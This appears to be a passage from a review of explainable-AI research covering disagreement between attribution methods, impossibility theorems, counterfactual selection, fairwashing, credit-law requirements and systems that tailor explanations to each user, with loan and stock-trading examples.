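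Fok and Weld argue that explanations have failed to improve people's decisions because of the tasks used. In their view, an explanation helps only if it lets people check the AI's answer. Their example is an AI that says whether there is a path through a maze. If it draws the path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting "age" and "prior offences" on a defendant's record doesn't let a judge check a prediction in this way, because even a perfectly faithful list of the model's reasons doesn't show whether the defendant will reoffend. Even in the maze, people can't check every answer, since a faulty path doesn't prove that no good path exists.

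Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination didn't do better, and in the remaining three it did, but it did just as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and it isn't always obvious which group a study belongs in. The highlights in Pafla and colleagues' study could point readers to the sentence that settled the question, yet they didn't help. However, the texts were under 200 words, so people could easily check the answer without highlights.

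Guo and colleagues offer a way to find out in advance whether a task leaves any room for explanations. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts goes with every outcome. An explanation computed from the facts of the case and the model's prediction tells this person nothing new. It can only help real people get more out of what is already in front of them. The most it could add is therefore

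Δ = R(facts) − R(nothing)

where R(facts) is the ideal decision-maker's average score when she sees the facts of each case, and R(nothing) is her score when she has to treat every case alike.

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants would repay, and even an ideal reader of their forms could predict repayment correctly only 83% of the time. A loan officer who approves everybody is right 80% of the time, so no explanation, however faithful or well chosen, could add more than 3 percentage points. For a simplified biopsy decision based on real hospital records, Guo and colleagues put the possible gain at about 25% of the score without any information. That leaves enough room for improvement that if explanations failed to help, the task alone couldn't be the reason, unless the doctors were already getting nearly everything out of the records by themselves.

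Fok and Weld's reading fits the most results of the three, but they apply it only to people who use an AI's advice to decide individual cases. The graduate students who learned that a classifier relied on snow needed to know what the model was doing, not whether any one animal was a wolf. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what counted against her also needs to know what the model was doing, and an explanation can't serve either purpose unless it is faithful.

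## When several explanations compete (from 2020)

If a rejected loan applicant asks what counted against her, LIME and SHAP may produce different explanations. The lender has to decide which one to send her, and an auditor which one to believe.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature helped or hurt. They didn't mind differences in the scores themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One interviewee had seen two explanations disagree about whether the same bankruptcy pushed towards or against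 refusing a loan.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Suppose two methods list these top four features for our applicant, with a sign for the direction of each (the second list is invented):

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio (−) | Debt ratio (−) |
| 2 | Missed payment (−) | Missed payment (+) |
| 3 | Postcode (−) | Income (+) |
| 4 | Income (+) | Short job tenure (−) |

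- *Feature agreement* is the share of features on both lists, here 3/4.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the same position, which leaves debt and the missed payment, or 2/4.
- *Sign agreement* requires the same direction but not the same position, which leaves debt and income, or 2/4.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires both, which leaves only debt, or 1/4.

Two further measures compare how two methods order any features a user cares about. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

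They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using data on criminal defendants, German credit applicants, news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to large neural networks. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP mostly agreed about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was only 0.001 between the single-pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and those from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features.

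In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for one of the models of defendants. In 68% of their answers, they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they often cited a method's theory or how recent it was (33%), or said that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), which amounts to choosing by plausibility.

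The survey also asked how people resolved such disagreements at work. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work (86%) described using an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite algorithm, or having no method. The other two proposed measuring something like fidelity. Because the sample is so small, the 86% figure is less reliable than it may seem.

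### Different neighbourhoods

Methods can disagree without any of them being broken. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the opaque one around a single case. The methods differ in which altered cases they use, called the *neighbourhood*, and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes:

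| Method | How it alters the case | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion | Switches features off | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input between zero and its full size | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input down very slightly | Slopes |

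This explains a pattern Krishna and colleagues had found in tabular data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Two explanations can differ and both be correct, even for a simple model. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 0.05 from an applicant's score for each loan she already has, and she has four. The gradient is −0.05, the effect of one more loan. Gradient × input is −0.20, the effect of all four.

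Han and colleagues prefer the first kind of answer for features that vary continuously. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or Occlusion. Their test is whether a method recovers the model when the model is itself simple enough to serve as an explanation. For the lender's formula, that means returning −0.05, the number in the formula. The test is sensible for a developer, but an applicant who asks how much her loans hurt her wants −0.20.

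They also proved that no explanation is best everywhere. Let f be the model and G the family of simple models that can serve as explanations, and define

d = the smallest, over all g in G, of the largest error that g makes on any input

However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because, by the definition of d, every g in G is wrong by at least d on some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

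The earlier model outputs 1 only if inputs A and B are both present. For any linear model, the outputs for "both" and "neither" have the same total as the outputs for "A only" and "B only". In the earlier model, those totals are 1 and 0. A linear model's errors on the four outputs must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one output is off by ¼ or more, and d is ¼.

The theorem doesn't specify how far from the applicant the explanation fails. If it fails only for applicants very unlike her, it does her little harm. But in practice the neighbourhood also affects how researchers judge the methods. Han and colleagues ran deletion tests on a neural network that predicted life expectancy. When they set features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. So when someone picks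 a method by its score on a faithfulness test, their choice of test partly determines which method they pick.

### A theorem about what readers can infer

People usually want to infer something from a score, such as whether a raise would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for some widely used methods this inference can be no better than a random guess. The theorem has three conditions:

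- The method is *complete*, so its scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline, such as the average output for a comparison group.
- The method is *linear*, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations.
- The family of possible models is rich enough that the model's behaviour near one case can vary a lot without affecting its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

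SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. To see how the proof works, imagine two lenders whose models use nothing but income. Their comparison group has equal numbers of people at four income levels, and the applicant earns £30,000:

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £40,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
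| £50,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Income is the only feature, so any complete method must give it a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in both models. Yet a raise to £40,000 would double her score with lender A and halve it with lender B. Someone who sees only the −0.2 must give the same answer for both lenders about whether a raise would help, and so will be wrong about one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help. Someone who says "a raise would help" with probability p is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, which averages to one half, the same as tossing a coin. The general proof uses the same approach with many features. The model can behave in any way near the case, and is then adjusted elsewhere until the scores match.

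Lender B's model is bizarre, and the theorem shows only that the score alone can't rule out such a model, not that real models often look like it. The −0.2 is also faithful as a statement of how far this income puts her below the average, but a reader would be wrong to take it as advice.

The theorem still leaves several ways to learn how a model behaves. If a reader knows that the model is linear, the scores can support the inference. The gradient, which isn't complete, correctly describes the effect of a tiny change. Anyone who can run the model can enter £40,000 and see the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining exactly what someone needs to know, because running the model repeatedly can then work better than a complicated attribution method.

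An explanation can also become more useful when the reader knows something else about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a reader learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Common explanations add nothing under weak or no assumptions about the model, but they become informative if the reader can assume that the model is simple or robust. For example, if a lender guaranteed that a higher income never lowers a score, the applicant could rule out lender B's model.

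Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily show which explanation is right either. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that translates English into Spanish and has a unit that is active whenever the program chooses the masculine "el". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The program guesses a person's gender from their profession only if the unit stands for "doctor". To find out which it is, researchers would have to try sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor.

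### Choosing among counterfactuals

Entering £40,000 and reporting the result gives a counterfactual explanation. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that such statements are always true of the model, because they report its actual output. The difficulty is that so many of them are true. Their method, DiCE, chooses a set of k altered cases, c₁ to cₖ, for a person x by minimising

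average of yloss(f(cᵢ)) + λ₁ × average of dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first term covers *validity*, whether the altered case gets the other outcome. It falls to zero once the model's output is safely past the threshold, so it does not push DiCE to recommend a bigger change than necessary.

The second term favours counterfactuals close to the original input. For a number such as income, DiCE divides the change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. For a category, any change is a distance of 1, so gaining a doctorate counts as much as changing the stated purpose of the loan. Mothilal and colleagues knew this was crude and let users set their own weights.

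The third term rewards sets whose members differ from each other. For two cases at distance d from each other, diversity is

1 − 1/(1 + d)²

DiCE's diversity score for two cases is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so it rises fastest when the cases are close together. For the refused applicant, two copies of "average debt and no missed payment" would score 0. The score would favour showing her the debt-and-postcode pair as well, which takes away some of the lender's freedom to choose between them.

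The λs set the balance between closeness and diversity. Mothilal and colleagues tried various values and used 0.5 for closeness and 1 for diversity. On four datasets, nearly all the altered cases were valid, and they were generally more diverse than those from other methods but further from the original person. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) compares DiCE with a newer method and reports the same trade-off. DiCE gave more varied suggestions on two of five datasets, but they were often less close to the original person. Its suggestions also changed more when the researchers slightly altered the person's data, so two nearly identical applicants might get quite different advice.

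A change can be small by these measures and still be impossible. Users of DiCE can hold a feature constant or limit its range, but some constraints involve two features at once. In census data, about 80% of the altered cases changed the person's level of education. More than a third of those were infeasible, mostly because they gave the person a higher degree without making them older. Mothilal and colleagues filtered these out afterwards, using user-supplied rules about which changes require others.

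Filtering out infeasible counterfactuals helps a person who wants advice, but it can hide evidence that an auditor needs. For one African-American defendant whom a model predicted would reoffend, DiCE generated a counterfactual in which changing her race to Caucasian reversed the prediction. She could not act on that, but it is very good evidence of a problem with the model.

As a test of these sets, a simple program learned from the altered cases and then guessed the model's other predictions nearby. With four altered cases from the census data, its F1 score was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for LIME's linear model. Nobody tested the sets on people, who might generalise from examples differently.

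### Explainers with an interest in the answer

So far, the person choosing the explanation has been trying to help. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants its unfair model to look fair. They defined *fairwashing* as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. The company searches for a surrogate model that closely imitates the real one but treats groups more equally, and shows the auditor this surrogate.

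Their search adapts CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's short list of rules. It looks for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

and collects many good candidates, from which the company can take its pick. Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable outcome.

A surrogate can agree with a model on almost every case and still hide much of its discrimination, if the cases where they disagree are chosen carefully. Suppose a lender's model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and a surrogate approves the same people plus ten more women. The surrogate disagrees with the model on only ten of the 200 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but it shows a gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

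Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how far this can go. They required surrogates to be less than half as unfair as the models they explained, on several definitions of unfairness. Fidelity stayed above 92% for census data, 96% for a bank's marketing data, 81% for criminal defendants and 90% for credit card customers. The result for defendants matters more than the one for credit card customers, because the original models had gaps of 24 to 28 percentage points for defendants and only about 2 or 3 for credit card customers. The surrogates did about as well on people the company hadn't used in the search, so an auditor who checks fidelity on a fresh sample won't catch the trick.

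A company may not even need to search. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refusal. In a cooperative setting, several explanations of one decision can be a help. In an adversarial one, the company can pick whichever suits it, and every option may look respectable:

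- **The method and its settings.** On the German credit data, with an ordinary opaque model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- **The model.** Two models can perform equally well and have different explanations. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a typical person that worked for one credit model also worked for another that had made the same decision.
- **The comparison data.** In a small artificial example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the SHAP score from one feature to the other.

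They also argue that an examiner who can check a company's explanations doesn't need them. To check that the explanations are related to the model at all, she must at least be able to run the model on cases of her choosing, and then she can test it for discrimination directly. They conclude that explanations of this kind are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. If society won't give companies so much discretion, they argue, it has to forbid opaque models and require readable or otherwise constrained ones.

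Bordt and colleagues are probably right that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, but part of this argument goes too far, because an explanation can still be false. Our applicant's refusal has two equally good counterfactuals, yet "Your income counted against you" is untrue. An examiner can reject false explanations like this one without knowing which true explanation is best.

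The dilemma also assumes that the examiner and the applicant want the same thing. If somebody recorded another person's missed payment in the applicant's file, testing how the model treats men and women won't reveal the error, but a letter that mentions a missed payment might lead her to complain. She can't run the model herself, so she has to rely on the letter.

Regulators could remove two of the three choices listed above by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. The company would still choose the model, and it is hard to see how an examiner could object to its choice of one reasonable model over another.

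Readable models wouldn't remove the problem either. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate, but say they know of no research on the question. The loan model is as readable as a model can be, and the lender can still decide whether to mention the postcode.

### What lenders have to tell people

US credit law addresses this adversarial case. The principal reasons a lender gives for a refusal must be specific and, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary, must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The law therefore requires faithful explanations, which offers some protection against fairwashing. If the postcode was a principal reason for a refusal, a surrogate that omits it produces an unlawful list of reasons, even if the surrogate has a fidelity of 95%.

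The rule is much looser about selection. The commentary doesn't require any one method for picking the reasons. It accepts either of the two comparison groups from the first section, which give very different scores for the postcode, and any other method with substantially similar results. The bureau thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help, which wouldn't matter for our applicant because only four features hurt her. With a model that has hundreds of features, the lender has a lot of discretion over which reasons to give.

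A lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against somebody. The two lenders with identical Shapley values could therefore send the same acceptable notice, "Debt, missed payment," even though one refuses only people with both problems and the other refuses people with either.

Bordt and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, as creating no general right to an explanation. They expected that the Court of Justice would have to decide what the law did require. The court ruled on this for automated decisions in February 2025, in the Austrian credit-check case described in the first section.

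The judgment also requires companies that plead trade secrets to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to know against the company's interest in secrecy. This could bring an outsider closer to the access that Bordt and colleagues think an examiner needs. By their reasoning, the outsider should then ignore the explanation and test the system. But in the Austrian case, the Viennese court suspected the firm of giving one customer a false account of her own profile, which no general test of the scoring system would have revealed.

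The judgment accepts counterfactual statements but gives no rule for choosing among the hundred or more that might be true of one person. People must also be able to understand which of their data the process used. If a lender told our applicant only about her debt and her missed payment, it would therefore also have to disclose that it had used her postcode, though apparently not that a different postcode could have helped to reverse the refusal.

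## Systems that choose explanations for each user (from 2022)

Most of the experiments on people described earlier gave everyone in a group the same explanation, whatever each person knew or needed. Since 2022, several researchers have built systems that choose an explanation for each user. Such a system can choose which parts of an explanation to show, such as two of the five contributions in the loan table, and which type to use, such as a list of contributions or a counterfactual. It can also choose whether to show an explanation at all, since people sometimes do better without one.

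### Greying out what the reader would ignore

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, chose the parts by asking people what they considered relevant. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues later used the same title for a different idea.) Their system helps people judge whether film reviews are positive or negative:

1. A classifier labels each review, and LIME supplies the ten words that carried the most weight.
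2. The user goes through ten sample reviews, which submodular pick has chosen for their widely used words. In the "open-ended" version she writes down the words she considers important. In the "critique" version she agrees or disagrees with each word that LIME highlighted.
3. A small model learns from about 100 of these judgements to predict whether she would find any other word relevant. It works on word embeddings, so her opinion of "awful" also affects its prediction for "dreadful".
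4. On new reviews, the interface keeps the colour on the LIME words that she would probably find relevant and greys out the rest.

In the first study, 118 online workers judged 20 reviews, with the AI wrong about half of them. One group saw ordinary LIME highlights, and the other two saw highlights selected from their own input. Selection had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, and the open-ended group did slightly worse than the others on both. People who had given input found the task more mentally demanding but also rated the AI more useful and felt they understood it better.

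The open-ended group gave poor input, naming 11 different words on average, while the critique group approved 52. The open-ended group's ten most common choices included words like "masterpiece" and "enjoyable" but none that would mark a bad review. The model had so little to learn from that it often greyed out "best" and "like".

The second study, with 161 people, dropped the input stage. Lai and colleagues pooled the critiques from the first study by majority vote and trained one model for everybody. Half the participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and again selection brought no improvement. The other half judged randomly drawn reviews, and there the results were much better:

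| Randomly drawn reviews | Ordinary highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews judged correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | about 94% | about 95% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The middle row follows from the other two because the AI was right half the time. The results show the pattern a useful explanation should produce, which appeared in few earlier experiments. The extra workload and the gain in perceived usefulness both disappeared, so people in the first study probably liked having a say more than they liked the selected highlights.

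Lai and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed set of reviews, because two of the 20 reviews accounted for a large share of people's mistakes. Their explanation is plausible, and random reviews are the better test. But the good result comes from one comparison of about 80 people, and the same method failed three times on the fixed set, counting both versions in the first study.

The improvement also had little to do with personalisation, since everybody in the second study got highlights from the same model. Lai and colleagues' analysis suggests a different cause. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the *correct* answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%, because the greyed-out words had often misled the classifier. In effect, the panel's knowledge of film reviews corrected some of the AI's mistakes. A panel that knew little about the task couldn't have done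 this, so Lai and colleagues suggest using experts for harder subjects.

### Does the filter hide the model's bad reasons?

A filter that keeps what people consider relevant will tend to remove reasons they would never have thought of, including some of a model's worst. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies relied on the snow, but most people asked to mark the relevant parts of a wolf photograph would mark the animal. A filter trained on their answers would hide the snow, and the graduate students who caught the fault would not have seen it. Similarly, a filter would hide our applicant's postcode from a loan officer who thinks only of debts and payment records.

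The criticism is right for debugging and auditing. It is weaker when someone only wants to decide whether one review is positive. Lai and colleagues also greyed words out instead of removing them, so participants could still see that the classifier had used "this" and "to". The researchers suggest that the grey words may even have helped by showing where the AI's reasons differed from sensible ones.

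Their evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants with selected highlights agreed more strongly that they had "a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions", but nobody gave them a simulatability test, which would have settled whether they did by asking them to predict what the AI would do. Highlights that play down the classifier's odd behavior may well reduce users' understanding of it even as they feel they understand it better.

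Several safeguards are possible:

- Keep the full explanation and add emphasis to the relevant parts, which Lai and colleagues recommend where faithfulness is critical.
- Let users switch the filter off.
- State how much the hidden features contributed. If the lender hides the postcode, the visible figures give the applicant 0.28 instead of her real score of 0.18, and a line reading "other factors: −0.10" would tell her that something is missing.
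- Change what the filter looks for.

Lai and colleagues describe two alternatives to relevance. *Abnormality* favours features a person would not expect, which suits a developer and would highlight the snow. *Changeability* favours features the person can change, which suits a loan applicant. They suggest building changeability into the distance measure that counterfactual methods use. This could break the tie between our applicant's two pairs of changes. If she says that moving house would be easy but waiting for the missed payment to age would be hard, the debt and the postcode become the closer pair. The lender has to ask her, though, because circumstances differ so much that a panel of similar people is a poor substitute.

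Whoever picks the panel can also influence the result. Lai and colleagues ask how regulators could stop a developer from deliberately misrepresenting users. A lender, for instance, could recruit people who consider postcodes irrelevant.

### Keeping every sentence and changing the order

A system can also emphasise some parts by reordering them, without hiding any. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) first had 122 people write their interpretations of four situations, such as choosing a mobile phone plan. Each situation came with six pieces of information: price, access, what the offer includes, what the experience is like, availability and terms of use. Software measured how prominent each piece was in a person's writing and which pieces the person mentioned together.

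The ordering rule then sorts six ready-made sentences about a new recommendation, such as a concert, by how prominent each kind of information was in the person's earlier writing. Next, it takes the two kinds that the person most often mentioned together and moves the later sentence up to directly follow the earlier one. If somebody tends to discuss price and access together, the access sentence might move from sixth place to second.

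Each participant read four recommendations, one in each kind of order. After the text had disappeared, they said whether they would accept the recommendation and answered two questions about it:

| Source of the order | Questions answered correctly | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own writing | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% | 45.9% |
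| A language model given the reader's profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

The differences in comprehension were significant, but those in acceptance were not. A gain of 20 percentage points from rearranging six short sentences is surprisingly large and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each person's profile came from only four pieces of writing. The scores also partly measure memory, because people could no longer see the text when they answered the questions. Nearly all the benefit must come from the sorting, because moving the pair together changed the order for only 28 of the 122 people. The study did not include an order based on asking people what mattered to them.

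The sentences also gave facts about the event and did not describe how a recommender had worked, so the study concerns how to present true information and has no bearing on faithfulness. Ordering is still an attractive way to select, because it removes nothing, and a reader who looks for the postcode will find it on the list.

### Learning by trial which type works

Asking users works less well for choosing between types of explanation, because few people know in advance whether highlights or examples will help them. The system in *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) tries different types to find out which help. It treats the choice as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts may miss a better one if she only plays the one that has paid best so far, but each test of another machine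 may waste a coin.

Their method, LinUCB, gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty about that prediction

Suppose highlights have a predicted reward of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02 after many trials, and examples have a predicted reward of 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.10. With α at 1, the scores are 0.32 and 0.35, so the system tries examples, and the result reduces the uncertainty of their predicted reward. If examples do worse, their score soon drops below that of highlights and the system returns to highlights.

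The task was Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. An AI's best guess was always on screen, and the system could switch these aids on or off for each question:

- the AI's top five guesses, with its confidence in each;
- similar questions from its training data;
- highlighted words in the question;
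- highlighted words in the similar questions;
- "Autopilot", a signal to answer now or wait, based on how far the AI's top guess is ahead of its second.

Highlights in the similar questions make sense only if those questions are shown and the main question is highlighted too, which leaves 20 combinations of aids, including no aids at all. The system predicted the reward from the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record. The reward was the estimated chance of beating an opponent, so a right answer counted for 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

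Twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions each, and 20 trivia enthusiasts played 144 in a live tournament. In both groups, players whose aids the system chose scored higher on average than those who saw every aid, a random selection, or Autopilot alone. With system-chosen aids, the enthusiasts also beat the AI playing by itself, while the crowdworkers only matched it and scored only slightly higher than crowdworkers who saw every aid.

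With 20 people spread over several conditions, a few strong players could produce differences like these. The system also learned slowly. With the enthusiasts, it at first favored the list of guesses and took about 60 questions to settle on ranking highlighted words in the question first, similar questions second and the list third. The crowdworkers' game had ended by that point. A bank customer who sees one loan decision every few years would never provide enough trials for a bandit, so it would have to learn from other people's results.

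A bandit also optimizes only its reward. If its options included Jacovi and Goldberg's trick highlights, which reveal when the AI is wrong, it would learn to show them constantly, because players would win more.

### Choosing by argument

*Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) presents a system designed to let people inspect and dispute its choice of explanation method. The system has written rules for and against each method, and rules about which arguments are stronger. It accepts the arguments that nothing defeats, rejects any that those arguments defeat, and repeats until it has a final set of accepted arguments. If no method remains, it shows a default explanation. The user can read the whole chain of reasons.

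Methnani and colleagues give the example of an estate agency that must tell a seller why its model valued her house at less than she had hoped. The agency can use LIME or a counterfactual explanation. Its first priority is trustworthiness, followed by low computing requirements and then brevity. Because Slack and colleagues showed that people can fool LIME, Methnani and colleagues conclude that the agency should use a counterfactual, such as telling the seller that one more balcony would have raised the valuation to the price she wanted.

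The conclusion is sensible, but their rules don't lead to it. The only rule that can reject a method applies to methods that need a lot of computation, and they list counterfactuals as needing a lot and LIME as needing little. None of their listed facts makes counterfactuals trustworthy enough to override this, so the rules, read literally, pick LIME. This mistake still supports their case for visible reasoning, because anyone who reads the rules can find it, whereas a mistake inside Feng and Boyd-Graber's bandit would be very hard to spot.

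The rules also depend on who writes them. The agency in the example values trustworthiness partly because its customers have begun to doubt its services. Methnani and colleagues rely on the visible log to expose such motives. They left user testing of the system to later work.

### Routing questions with a language model

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, look at the same choice from the user's side. What they call "the selection problem" is narrower than the problem of selection discussed so far, because it concerns only the choice of technique. Their argument runs as follows:

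1. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve what a given user is unsure about.
2. Users express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional interfaces require somebody to pick a technique.
3. We can't assume that users know which technique answers which question.
4. So the technique they pick may not be one that would help.

In symbols, the problem occurs when ê ∉ E\*(ω), where ê is the chosen technique and E\*(ω) is the set of techniques that would resolve the user's state of uncertainty, ω.

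The argument depends most on the third premise. Vlases and Morrison support it by pointing out that researchers needed to build the question bank at all, and that people who used it found some of its questions hard to tell apart. This shows that the matching is difficult, but not how often users get it wrong, and Vlases and Morrison call for studies to find out. In many products, the developer has already chosen the technique for the user. They count this as the same problem, since the developer may not know what the user wants to ask.

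Their remedy is to let the system do the matching. The user types a question, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in their medical imaging example) classifies it and calls one of four explanation tools. Users who know what they want can call a tool directly. The model could also ask about the user's goal before choosing a tool, which would help with vague questions such as "Why?"

Nobody has yet compared the router with a plain menu of tools. The router may well work, since language models are good at interpreting questions, but the argument for it also needs the premise that the model matches questions to tools reliably. Even perfect routing would determine only the type of explanation. A counterfactual tool would still need a rule for whether to mention our applicant's postcode.

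A language model can also make that choice. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a system that gives students feedback on their predicted performance, selects causes in a separate stage. Its evaluation checks the text against criteria from research on human explanation, such as whether it picks a few factors based on their necessity. A good score means that the text followed the theory, but not necessarily that it helped the student.

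### When to show nothing

Feng and Boyd-Graber's bandit could withhold all aids if it predicted the player would do better without them. Other systems use fixed triggers. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a game in which an AI partner tells the human player what it is trying to do. In a pilot with eight graduate students, the partner produced a new explanation at every step. The students couldn't keep up, and many messages reflected small changes of plan that didn't matter to them. The researchers then limited explanations to certain triggering events and kept each written explanation on screen for four seconds.

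Showing less can also annoy people. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. Participants preferred explanations that were always visible to ones that appeared and disappeared at the wrong moments. The paper recommends showing explanations when the AI may be wrong or when the user is surprised or confused, but both conditions are hard to detect. If a system could reliably detect its own errors, it would be better for it to flag them plainly or correct the answer than to show an explanation.

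The two findings are compatible, since a player in a fast game has little attention to spare, while someone glancing at a recommendation can ignore the reasons. Neither study measured whether people made better decisions with fewer explanations.

### X-Selector: choosing explanations by their effect

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, combined these choices in a system called X-Selector, which picks parts and types together and can also show nothing. They tested it in a stock-trading game. Each day a model predicts whether a share price will rise, stay level or fall, and the player decides how much to buy or sell. X-Selector then works like this:

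1. It collects nine possible explanations: a heatmap of the price chart for each of the three outcomes, and two sentences arguing for each outcome. This gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, from none to all nine.
2. A second model, trained on earlier players' decisions, predicts what this player would do after seeing each combination. It takes into account the order she had in mind before seeing the AI's prediction.
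3. A third model, trained to make money in the game, works out what she *ought* to do.
4. X-Selector shows the combination for which the difference between the two is smallest.

As a formula, with x for a combination of explanations:

chosen x = the x that minimises | expected user decision given x − expected AI decision |

Suppose the AI would buy 300 shares, and the player would probably buy 100 with no explanation, 260 with one heatmap and 450 with every argument that the price will rise. X-Selector shows her the heatmap because 260 is closest to 300, but it never shows her the AI's figure.

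Fukuchi and Yamada ran the game in one period when the price predictions were 75% accurate and another when they were 33% accurate, no better than chance. In the accurate period, the 39 players with X-Selector traded more like the AI than earlier players had, and generally made more money than those who saw all nine explanations or only the ones for the most likely outcome. In the inaccurate period, the 35 players with X-Selector did not follow the AI more closely. They did about as well as those who saw only the explanations for the most likely outcome, and worse than those who saw all nine.

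Fukuchi and Yamada think players may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and ignored its guidance. The model of the players may also have predicted their behavior badly in that period. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.43 with what people did. Each period involved a single company's shares, so a different price history might have changed the ranking.

Most of the material X-Selector chose from was designed to persuade. A separate language model, GPT-4V, had written arguments for all three outcomes from each chart, without access to how the price model reached its prediction. These arguments were especially loose post-hoc explanations, and two thirds of them supported outcomes that the price model rated less likely.

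### Guidance or persuasion

Fukuchi and Yamada describe their approach as *libertarian paternalism*, the idea of steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They did not show players the AI's recommended trade, in order to protect the players' autonomy, though they note that X-Selector could show it. One could argue at least as easily that showing the trade would protect autonomy better, since people can resist a recommendation more easily if they know what it is.

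The more serious problem is that the formula includes the AI's decision but not whether that decision is right. If X-Selector worked perfectly, it would cause over-reliance, because every player would follow the AI's decision even when it was wrong. The players would then add nothing to the result.

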